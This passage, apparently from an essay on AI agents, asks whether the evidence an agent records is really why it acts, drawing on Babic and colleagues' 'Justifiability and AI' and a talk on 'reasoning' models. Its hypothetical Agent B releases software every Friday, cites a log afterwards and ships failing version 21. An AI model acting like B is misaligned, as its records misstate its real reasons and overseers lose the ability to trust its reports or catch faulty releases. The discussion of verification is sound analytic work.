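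To test whether an agent acted because of the recorded evidence, one would have to alter the log and run the agent again. Zhao and colleagues came close to this in their study of licensed actions, in which they varied what a search returned and counted how often agents acted. Such experiments show how an agent tends to respond to evidence, but they cannot establish why it acted on one past occasion, because it might rely on the log in one run and on something else in the next.

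### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that whether the recorded evidence is why a system acted matters less than it seems. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to find out what actually moved the judge. Similarly, a patient whom an algorithm ranks low in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether the ranking is fair, and a description of the algorithm's inner workings would not settle that.

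In their view, a justification may come after the decision, and people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works.

By this standard, a justification term is useful even if someone attaches it later. But the term takes the team's rule as given, whereas Babic and colleagues also want moral reasoning about benefits and harms. They doubt that a machine should do that reasoning.

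*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a stricter philosophical tradition. It holds that an agent rationally infers a conclusion only if it interprets the evidence in a particular way and draws the conclusion because of that interpretation. By this standard, an agent that decides first and then finds a correct record has not inferred its decision from that record. The abstract concedes that this tradition may overintellectualize inference, but argues that engineers have practical reasons to consider it.

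Two agents have each released twenty versions of a program, and every version had passed its tests. Agent A releases a version because the log shows that the tests passed, while Agent B releases one every Friday and then looks for a log to cite. Their records are equally correct. Babic and colleagues' appeals court would uphold all forty decisions, and rightly, because the users received tested programs and B's habit did not harm them.

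Then version 21 fails its tests. A waits, and B releases it on Friday. B's twenty correct records gave no sign of this, because the tests had passed every time. Babic and colleagues could reply that B was never reliable, so their standard did not support trusting it. But to discover this before version 21, someone would have had to give B a log of failed tests, which is also how one would test whether B bases its decisions on the log. So applying their reliability requirement to new situations means answering much of the question of whether the system's decisions are based on the recorded evidence.

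Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for judges. An appeals court would want to know if the trial judge took a bribe, even if the written opinion was sound. One reason is that a bribed judge might have ruled the same way even if the law had favored the other side. They also say that we want to know people's motivations to decide whether to trust them in future, but that machines are "only useful or not useful". B's Friday habit may not be a motivation in the human sense, but knowing about it would have let the team predict what happened to version 21.

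The stricter tradition's standard is harder to verify by testing. An agent might respond correctly to every log it is tested on and still, like Lacy, follow a rule that fails on other inputs. Finding such a rule might require examining how the agent reaches its conclusions.

A team can avoid some of this difficulty by having a program check the record before each release. The release then depends on the record, even though B's proposal does not. B could not release version 21, because B would have no evidence that the tests passed. EG-VAR works similarly, publishing only the answer that its proof contains.

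This protection covers only the conditions in the team's rule. Suppose version 22 passes its tests, but somebody has just reported a security fault that the tests do not cover. Both agents can produce a valid record for the release. If A considers only the log and the rule, it will release version 22 too, for the reason it records.
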